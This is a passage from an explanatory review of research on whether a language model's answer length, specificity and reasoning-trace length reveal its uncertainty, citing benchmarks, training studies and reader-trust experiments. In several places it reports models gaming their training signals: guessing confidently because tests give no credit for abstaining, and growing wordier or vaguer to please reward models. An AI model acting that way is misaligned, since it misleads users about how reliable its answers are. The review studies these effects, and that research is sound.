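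A short answer is not always safer. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, found that telling models to be concise made 11 of 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. A model needs some room to explain why a question's premise is false.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

The largest body of evidence that unsure models write more comes from reasoning traces. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), from Apple and two universities, tested whether a long trace is a sign of a wrong answer. They used six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Developers had made all six by training Qwen2.5 models further, and those starting models were also available, so the researchers could compare behaviour before and after the reasoning training.

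Each model answered up to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, covering trivia, science, medicine, general exams and predictions of people's incomes from census data. The researchers treated a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence and calculated its AUROC. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence in words, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They also combined the two signals by putting them on a common scale and adding them. The averages over the ten datasets for the larger models were:

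| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (before reasoning training) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| iw-SFT | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

When the researchers asked the models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100 instead, their ratings did slightly better than trace length in three of the four reasoning models. Combining the ratings with trace length did better than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons, so trace length contains some information that the stated confidence leaves out. Trace length was just as informative when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

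Performance varied widely between datasets. For OpenThinker2, trace length scored 0.85 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA but only 0.60 on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, fewer than half of which the model got right. Devic and colleagues warn that the signal may be poor wherever a model is mostly wrong.

They found that length revealed little about accuracy before reasoning training, and concluded that the training fundamentally changes the relation between the two. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this because it found length equally informative on mathematics problems in models without such training. Later work has also found that wrong answers tend to be longer. For instance, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the lengths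 of right and wrong traces overlapped so much that length is a poor guide to any single answer.

Difficulty is the obvious alternative explanation, because hard questions need more steps and models get more of them wrong. Devic and colleagues therefore tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems that another language model had already sorted by difficulty. Traces for right answers got longer as the problems got harder, but even among problems of the same level, trace length separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Length therefore reflects more than those difficulty ratings. The result can't rule out difficulty altogether, because problems within a level differ, and a problem rated easy may be hard for OpenThinker2.

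The training method could also have produced the association by accident. *GRPO*, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, gives each response a positive or negative score and divides it by the number of tokens. A wrong response with a score of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. This encourages a model to write longer responses when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right, whether or not it is unsure.

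To check, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, once with ordinary GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The AUROC of trace length rose from 0.56 to 0.59 both times, so length can become more informative without the bias in GRPO. However, the increase was much larger in the 32-billion-parameter models. Those models all learned, directly or indirectly, from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO, so some of their stronger signal could still come from that bias.

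Devic and colleagues prefer an explanation based on *forking tokens*, which are tokens at which the model's probabilities are typically spread over many options, so the text could continue in very different directions. Common examples are "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "alternatively". For each model and dataset, they found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probabilities, and counted how often these tokens appeared in each trace.

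In the reasoning models, these counts correlated strongly with trace length (the median rank correlation was above 0.8) and were about as informative. For OpenThinker2, the AUROC averaged 0.74 for the 50 tokens together and 0.73 for trace length. The best single token for each dataset, most often "maybe", averaged 0.72, but this figure is biased upward because the researchers chose the token after seeing the results.

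A model divided between two answers might write "maybe", follow one, write "wait", try the other, and end up with a long trace, while a model with no serious alternative would go straight to the answer. But a longer text will contain more of almost any common word, so a correlation between length and the number of forking tokens doesn't show which causes the other. The better evidence is that the count became more informative as the researchers added tokens to it in order of entropy, until it was as informative as length.

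### Saying more and committing to less

These findings seem to contradict the view that an unsure model says less, but an answer can be both longer and less specific, like the long paragraph about Einstein's birth. If a model wrote such a paragraph because it was unsure of the date, the paragraph would support both views.

Some verbosity compensation is vague in this way. "It is very large" uses four words to avoid giving a number. But in other cases the two views conflict. "Pig, donkey, rabbit" names three specific animals, and "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" gives both a name and a time, when a cautious speaker would have given less detail. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how specific the claims in verbose answers were, so their results don't show which kind is more common. They also told every model to be brief, so it is hard to say how much detail the models would have given without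 that instruction.

The biography experiments fit the first view better than they seem to. Facts exhaustion requires that a model writing only 100 words tend to choose facts it has good grounds for, as a careful speaker would. The model makes mistakes when the user demands more. The user also sets the length, so it can't show how sure the model is. If the user asks for 500 words, a biography of Einstein and one of an obscure judge will be equally long.

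Trace length doesn't show how long or specific the final answer is. Devic and colleagues told the models to state their final answers as concisely as possible, so even a very long trace could lead to a short, exact date. To test the two views against each other, researchers would have to let a model choose the length of its answers, then compare how many claims it makes and how specific they are on questions where its repeated samples agree and on questions where they conflict.

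## The view that other causes set length and detail

A model may give a full date because the question asks for one, or write 300 words because a developer told it to be thorough. On the third view, causes like these explain most of the length and detail of an answer, and an unsure model writes much as it would if it were sure. The best evidence about the question's influence comes from Granuscore, the automatic measure of granularity introduced earlier.

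### How Granuscore works

Granuscore gives a phrase or sentence a score from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean finer wording. Ellinger and colleagues built it on a language model that places concepts in a geometric space according to WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Specific concepts lie farther from the centre of the space than general ones, so distance from the centre gives a rough estimate of granularity. Granuscore also measures how close the phrase lies to 999 randomly chosen entries from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. A statistical model, trained on answers that earlier researchers had arranged from fine to coarse, combines these measurements into one number. The final score is the percentile at which the phrase would rank among about 119,000 WordNet nouns.

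For a sentence, Granuscore averages the scores of the phrases that refer to things. For a longer text, it drops the coarsest fifth of the sentences and averages the rest. Some of the researchers' own examples show the scale:

| Sentence | Granuscore |
|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29.3 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 54.8 |
| A sportsman was born in the United States. | 81.6 |

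In a test on short answers, Granuscore ordered 83.8% of pairs correctly, even though most pairs came from unrelated questions. Word count ordered 50.5% correctly, no better than it had done on answers to the same question. Length does go with detail in whole sentences, however. In tweets, reviews and news articles, the rank correlations between sentence length and people's ratings of specificity were between 0.45 and 0.68. A long sentence tends to contain more information, but its length is little help in judging how precise a given claim is, such as whether it names a day or a century.

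### Wrong answers and the questions behind them

Ellinger and colleagues then applied Granuscore to 16,689 questions from four public question sets. They used five open models, from the very small Qwen3 0.6B to DeepSeek V3.2, and ran one of them both with and without reasoning. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five complete sentences. Another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, marked each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. These are the average scores of the questions, the models' answers and the reference answers:

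| Text scored | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |

On average, wrong answers were the most specific and unattempted ones the least specific. If models became vaguer whenever they were likely to be wrong, wrong answers should have been less specific than right ones.

The questions that models got wrong were more specific, and the answers, right or wrong, stayed within about half a point of the questions' level of detail. Ellinger and colleagues conclude that models often keep to the level of detail the question implies, without adapting it to their confidence. For example, a model asked for the exact day of an event will often give one even if it knows only the year.

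Part of this match may come from the wording. A full-sentence answer usually repeats words from the question, as in "The headquarters of the company is in Leeds", and this repetition brings the two scores closer together. The right answers and the others also came from different mixes of questions. SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, supplied roughly 8% of the right answers but 31% of the others, because the models averaged only 7.8% on it. The study recorded whether each answer was right but did not measure how unsure the model was.

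The difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one is also small, at 3.6 points. In another of the researchers' examples, removing the word "rusty" from "He fixed his bike using a rusty wrench" changes the score by more than that, raising it from 67.2 to 72.7.

A larger difference appears when the model's answer is compared with the reference answer. Right answers were about 10 points coarser than the reference, wrong ones about 20 and unattempted ones about 24. Ellinger and colleagues tested whether this gap alone could predict failure, counting both wrong and unattempted answers as failures, and got an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of only 0.62. A user can't calculate the gap without the reference answer, and with it they could check directly whether the model was right.

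### Why guessing pays

Models may match the level of detail a question asks for because training rewards it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize models to do well on tests, and that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. They contrast two replies to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". If the test requires the exact day, the vaguer reply earns nothing, even if it is true.

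Suppose a model has learned that someone's birthday is in autumn but not the day. Autumn has about 91 days, so a guess has a 1 in 91 chance of being right and earns 0.011 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 11 points and state about 989 false birthdays, yet it would rank above a model that always abstained, which would make no mistakes but score 0.

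The same arithmetic applies to a model that knows part of the answer. If it is 40% sure of Einstein's full date of birth and 95% sure of the year, its expected scores are:

| Answer | If the test requires the full date | If the test accepts the year |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "1879" | 0 | 0.95 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The model's confidence is the same in both columns, but the best answer changes. Under the stricter test, the model should give the full date no matter how unlikely that date is to be right.

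Kalai and colleagues propose to change this by taking away points for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

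Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues restated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

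The argument shows what a model would gain by guessing, but it can't show how strongly models respond in training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the model got 70.1% of the problems right when it answered, so answering would earn more reward on average as long as "I don't know" earned less than 70.1% of the reward for a right answer. In every run where "I don't know" earned less than that, the model answered more than 20% of the test problems at the end of training. When "I don't know" earned enough above that level, the model answered 20% or fewer at the end of every run.

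A model that could solve about 70% of such problems but answered 20% or fewer must have declined to answer many that it could solve. Its abstentions reflected the reward as well as its uncertainty, so they were a poor guide to which problems were hard for it. Larger models may be more selective about when they abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

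### What raters reward

Many requests, such as those for exercise advice, have no single right answer. For these, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the language model can learn to write more on every subject, including those it knows well.

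Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained Llama 7B models, which are now very old, on three sets of preferences. They also repeated the training with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly the target length *L*, whatever the question and whatever the answer says. To compare the results, the researchers asked a panel of language models, set up to imitate human raters, to choose between each trained model's answers and those of the model before RLHF:

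| Preferences | Average tokens before RLHF | After standard RLHF | After length-only training | Win rate, standard | Win rate, length-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 100 | 230 | 118 | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 203 | 257 | 252 | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | 98 | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length, with no information about the subject, did about as well as one learned from preferences. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in the standard reward remained when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length. But the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, which averaged 141 tokens, won only 48% of comparisons, so the panel was not simply choosing the longer text. Length-only training must have changed something else, and the researchers suggest that it led the models to write more descriptively.

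More recent work has found that training also lengthens the answers of newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard RLHF training doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of user requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that discouraged needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference in length came from the training method rather than from what the model originally knew.

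Training can also push answers to be longer or shorter, depending on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalize them. Two language models with the same knowledge could therefore learn to write answers of different lengths if they were trained with different reward models.

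Whether raters prefer more specific answers is less clear. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or vagueness. A vague answer about exercise, for example, might say that it helps with weight and supports health, while a specific one would say that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. Three reviewers, four reward models and three general language models judged each pair. The models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. They also chose vague answers more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs.

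Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so the people who produced the training data may have penalized them less. If so, preference training could make answers longer and vaguer, while tests with a single right answer could make them more exact. A model could then answer a trivia question with a precise date and a question about exercise with a page of generalities, and be equally sure of both answers.

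### Settings and hidden instructions

Developers can also change the length and detail of answers after training. OpenAI lets programmers who build on its models set verbosity to low, medium (the default) or high. OpenAI says this setting influences the level of detail without imposing a hard limit. A separate setting caps the number of tokens.

The defaults also change between versions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise than GPT-5.5, while GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, formatted responses. The same question may therefore get a longer answer after an upgrade for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence.

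Programmers can also control length through a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users often can't see. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that this model's answers are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, and suggests instructions for shortening them, including "Keep disclaimers and caveats short". An application that uses this instruction may remove some expressions of doubt along with the padding, without its users knowing.

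According to the same guide, the *effort* setting controls how much the model thinks, but lowering it does not reliably shorten the visible answer.

These guides describe tendencies but don't measure them. One of them, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, explains that the model adjusts the length of its answer to how complex it judges the task to be, usually giving short answers to simple lookups and much longer ones to open-ended analysis. Models are often less sure about complex questions, so length could be associated with uncertainty without being caused by it.

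### What the view concedes

Training and settings can explain why one model writes more than another, but they don't rule out that the length or detail of a single model's answers shows how sure it is. If a new setting doubled the length of every answer, the AUROC of length would not change. The view also depends on the claim that a model's sure and unsure answers are similar in length and detail under the same instructions. Granuscore supports this claim only indirectly, since it compares right and wrong answers to different questions.

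Abstentions are a partial exception to this view. Unattempted answers scored 72.5 for granularity, coarser than either right or wrong ones, because they mostly consist of general statements that the model can't answer. Very coarse answers can therefore show uncertainty, although a reader can already see that from "I don't know". Among the answers that models attempted, the wrong ones were slightly finer than the right ones, so a reader who took precision as a sign of confidence would have trusted the wrong answers a little more.

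## Whether length still informs when other causes are held fixed

Long answers may be wrong more often only because the questions that need them are harder. Suppose a model answers 100 naming questions, such as "Who wrote *Emma*?", and 100 questions that ask for an explanation. Its naming answers are all 3 words long, and 90 are right. Its explanations are all 60 words long, and 50 are right.

That makes 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, or 140 × 60 = 8,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. If we treat a shorter answer as a more confident one, the pairs come out like this:

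| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Which is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Explanation | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | the right one |
| Naming | Naming | 90 × 10 = 900 | neither |
| Explanation | Explanation | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | neither |
| Explanation | Naming | 50 × 10 = 500 | the wrong one |

Ties count as half, so:

AUROC = (4,500 + ½ × 3,400) / 8,400 = 0.74

This AUROC is about as high as that of trace length in the reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested. But within each kind of question, every pair of answers is tied on length, so the AUROC is 0.5 and length has no predictive value.

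The pooled figure is still correct, and someone who saw only the lengths of the answers could use them to guess which ones were right. But length adds no information for a user who already knows whether their question needs a name or an explanation. Pooling can also hide a real effect. If the explanatory questions were easier, long answers could look reliable overall even if the longer answers to each kind of question were more often wrong.

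### When the marking depends on length

Length can also look informative because of how researchers decide which answers are right. Many studies compare the model's answer with a reference answer by counting the words they share. One common measure, the F1 version of ROUGE-L, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Honolulu", the answer "Honolulu" scores 1. The answer "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 2 × 1 × ⅙ / (1 + ⅙) = 0.29. This is below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the answer is marked wrong because of its extra words, even though it is correct.

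Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how marking errors affect AUROC. Random errors pull the AUROC of every uncertainty score towards 0.5 without favouring any score. Errors correlated with an uncertainty score are worse, because that score then gets credit for predicting the marker's mistakes.

For example, suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 80 of each are right. Length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If half of the right long answers are mistakenly marked wrong, 80 short answers but only 40 long ones count as right, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.71. If the same 40 errors were split equally between short and long answers, the AUROC would stay at 0.5.

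Santilli and colleagues found this distortion in practice. They tested eight uncertainty methods and seven ways of marking on four models and four sets of questions. When they marked answers by shared words or a similar automatic comparison, length alone was competitive with the other methods. When they used a language model to mark the answers, length ranked last. To see which marking method was most reliable, they had four people judge each of 450 answers, and the language models' marks matched those judgments best. The study covers only questions with a single short answer, and they recommend checking any language model marker against people before using it on a new task.

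This bias can't explain the accuracy gap that Zhang and colleagues reported for verbosity compensation. They measured recall, which extra words can't lower.

### Removing the length trend from a score

Uncertainty scores can depend on length even after researchers correct for it. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured this in translations, one-sentence news summaries and solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. When they multiplied the token probabilities together, longer outputs looked less certain, as expected. Averaging over the tokens to correct for this left a smaller bias in the opposite direction, with longer outputs looking more certain.

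For translation, neither trend was justified, because the quality of the translations hardly changed with their length. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to predict the uncertainty score from length, and kept only the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

predicted score = α × length + β

corrected score = actual score − predicted score

Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.30 for a 20-word output and 0.50 for a 60-word one. If the 20-word output scores 0.40 and the 60-word output scores 0.45, the longer one has the higher raw uncertainty. Adjusting for length reverses that order, because the longer output is more certain than usual for its length (−0.05) and the shorter one is less certain than usual (+0.10).

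However, length is sometimes related to quality. Longer solutions to the mathematics problems were more often wrong, while longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fitted a second line to predict quality from length, and subtracted that prediction as well. This raises the uncertainty score of outputs whose length predicts poor quality.

They measured how much average quality improved as they discarded the most uncertain outputs, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. In translation, the correction improved the result for the multiplied-probability score by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the measure of quality, and for perplexity by 0.02 to 0.05. The result for a score based on agreement among samples barely changed, because that score already depended little on length. In mathematics, the correction improved the result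 for perplexity by 0.09 but did not improve it for the multiplied-probability score, probably because that score already rated long solutions as uncertain.

Length was therefore a nuisance in translation but a useful sign in mathematics. The second line can't show why long solutions are more often wrong. The researchers' explanation is that complex problems need more steps, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. They also warn that a straight line may fit multi-step reasoning poorly. They used small open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024.

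### Length as a sign of refusal

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about pictures, and length did better than one of the best-known uncertainty scores in three of them. The test used questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. In 150 cases the photo was poor, for instance blurred or badly lit, and in another 150 both the photo and the question were clear. A good uncertainty score should be higher for the poor photos. The test therefore concerns doubt that comes from the input rather than from missing knowledge, and it does not check whether the answers were right.

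They compared length with semantic entropy, using ten sampled answers to each question. For the Gemini models, whose token probabilities aren't available, they estimated the probability of each meaning from its share of the ten answers. If seven answers mean one thing and three another, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or 2.30.

To see whether such scores detect anything beyond length, the researchers recalculated their AUROC in two ways. One compared only answers with exactly the same number of words. The other removed the length trend found in answers about clear photos. They kept the lower result. The table shows the best of four scores based on repeated samples after this control, together with the share of answers that were refusals:

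| Model | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score after length control | Refusals, poor / clear photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 71% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 63% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 46% / 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 51% / 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 24% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 19% / 0% |
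| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 19% / 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 8% / 1% |

Length was most informative in the models that most often refused to answer questions about poor photos, and it was useless in InternVL3.5-8B, which rarely refused. Much of its value therefore probably came from distinguishing refusals from ordinary answers. Readers can recognize a refusal such as "I can't make out the label" without measuring its length.

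The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues asked four of the models the same questions again with the instruction "Answer with a short phrase." Refusal rates for poor photos fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. For Gemma 4 12B, the AUROC of length dropped to 0.82 while that of the best uncertainty score rose to 0.88, so length no longer had the higher AUROC.

These figures also depend on an unusual measure of length, the number of words in an answer cut off after 20 tokens. Of Gemma 4 12B's answers about poor photos, 95% reached that limit. Some of the measured difference may come from how many words fit into 20 tokens, which depends on the vocabulary, rather than from how much the model would have written. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, controlling for the length of the full answer gave 0.66 rather than 0.51.

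### How well length carries over to other tasks

Length predicts correctness best in open-ended mathematics. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which keeps their training constant, along with four other models. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, short outputs predicted correct answers well in every case, with AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training.

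The study measured the length of everything the model wrote, including any reasoning trace. When a model has no separate trace, its working is part of the answer, so the result applies to text that a user would see. The marking can't have caused the result, because the study compared only the final numerical answers, regardless of how long the solutions were.

Difficulty is the more likely cause. The study attributes the high values to length rising with difficulty over a wide range in these problems. Easy problems with short solutions differ from hard problems with long ones in much the same way that the naming questions differ from the explanatory ones.

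One part of the study holds the question fixed by having each model answer every problem eight times. The usual way to choose a final answer is to take the most common one. If the shorter attempts were more trustworthy, giving them more weight should improve the choice. The study tested seven ways of weighting the votes by signs of confidence, including length, on all eight model settings and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The test is not very sensitive, though, because the weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time, and a shared wrong answer can win under any weighting.

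Length was also much less useful on other material. Its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. It was lower in every model on four other problem sets, pooled together, than on MATH-500. The drop was between 0.079 and 0.220, which left AUROC between about 0.71 and 0.78. Two of the four sets were multiple-choice, so the drop reflects a change of format as well as subject. Differences in difficulty between the pooled sets may also have raised these values.

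The study also offers evidence on the forking tokens that Devic and colleagues proposed to explain long traces. Counting words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. After the study removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. In that model, these words were informative only because longer texts contained more of them.

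### Changing the length on purpose

Comparing answers of similar length is another way to separate length from other signs of doubt. *U-Space* (2026) did this for three reasoning models on four sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics and graduate-level exams. It sorted the outputs into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results:

| Score | All outputs | Outputs of similar length |
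|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR (sensitivity to small random changes in the model) | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |

The fall in the first row is almost inevitable because outputs in the same group have nearly the same length, so it doesn't show that length was uninformative. The other rows are more useful because they show that TokUR had depended heavily on length, while semantic entropy had hardly depended on it.

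Outputs matched in this way still answer different questions, so *U-Space* includes an experiment in which only the length changed. The researchers asked Gemma 4 31B to answer 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers. Then they filled the reasoning trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on) and put the same answer after it. At every length, they checked that this answer was still the model's first choice. The counting was irrelevant to the questions, so a good uncertainty score should have stayed about the same.

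Scores that add up the uncertainty of every token rose as the counting went on, while scores that average it fell. Suppose a text has 100 tokens with an average uncertainty of 0.5, and someone adds 900 tokens of counting with an uncertainty of 0.01 each. The sum rises from 50 to 59, while the average falls from 0.5 to 0.059. The model therefore seems less sure if we use the sum and almost certain if we use the average, though its answer is the same. Vashurin and colleagues found that averaged scores favoured long outputs, perhaps also because predictable words lowered the average.

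Two scores changed less. The probability of the first token stayed nearly constant because its calculation ignores later tokens. A score that the researchers read from the model's internal state at the end of the trace changed a little at first and then levelled off.

This is the clearest evidence that length can change an uncertainty score even when the answer stays the same. But it doesn't test whether doubt makes a model write more or less. To test that, researchers would have to change how sure the model is and let it choose its own length. *U-Space* partly does this. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state in directions associated with doubt, the model hesitated even on simple questions.

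### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use one kind of question, such as when famous and obscure people were born, so that every answer needs about the same amount of text. A better test would ask each question twice, once with a document that contains the answer and once with an equally long document that doesn't, so that the question couldn't explain any difference in length between the two answers.

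Researchers should also keep the model, its version, its settings and the prompt the same, and the prompt should not ask for a particular length. They should measure uncertainty by whether repeated answers agree, since token scores can change with length even when uncertainty does not. They should grade answers without regard to length, and analyse refusals separately because a reader can already see the doubt in those.

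Finally, the result has to hold on new data, which AUROC alone can't show. Suppose researchers find that a model's answers about history are usually wrong when they exceed 40 words. If a new version of the model doubles the length of every answer, the AUROC will stay the same, but the 40-word rule will flag many correct answers. Researchers should therefore fix the cut-off on one set of questions and count how many answers the cut-off misclassifies on another.

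## Whether readers can tell

Even if a model's answers became shorter or vaguer as it grew less sure, this would help only readers who noticed the change and interpreted it correctly. Grice's traveller could infer that her companion didn't know the town because she could rule out other reasons for his vagueness. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has much less evidence for ruling out other reasons. In most experiments on this question, people trusted longer and more detailed answers more, including many that were wrong.

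### What readers learn from an ordinary explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence with that of 301 people who read their answers. They used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For the trivia questions, they used P(True), the model's own judgement of whether its answer was right. They then chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of these right, PaLM 2 got 50% and GPT-4o mini got 63%.

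In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its default explanation, but without its confidence score. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers' scores were only slightly above chance. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not score detectably higher. On the exam questions, readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

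The models could have written longer or vaguer explanations when they were unsure, but if they did, readers learned little from it. The answers themselves had little room for vagueness, since they were single letters or, for the trivia questions, typically two words. The models also wrote each explanation after choosing the answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that this order encourages assertive explanations, because a model that has chosen an answer then writes text that fits it.

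### Longer explanations win more trust

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths. Depending on the model, the median was 64 to 115 words for the long ones and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The briefest had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Each length came in three versions, worded "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". A new group of 179 people read the explanations, and different people saw different versions for the same question.

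Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with *Bayes factors*, which show how many times more likely the data would be if there were a real difference than if there were none. The factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones, and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements.

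Adding roughly a hundred words of explanation to a nine-word statement did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Readers who saw only the statement had to judge the answer mostly from what they already knew. Both figures may be lower than in the first experiment because the researchers assigned the stated confidence without regard to the model's own, which made "I am sure" useless as a guide to whether an answer was right.

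The researchers also set the length of the explanations in this experiment, so a short explanation was no more likely to come from an unsure model than a long one. The results therefore show that people respond to length even when it is unrelated to how sure the model is, but they can't show whether people would benefit from noticing when a model writes little because it knows little.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers that had explanations with answers that had none. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got these questions right. Each participant saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Theta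 was right half the time. Some of its responses consisted of the answer alone, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, and how often they were right overall:

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
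| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

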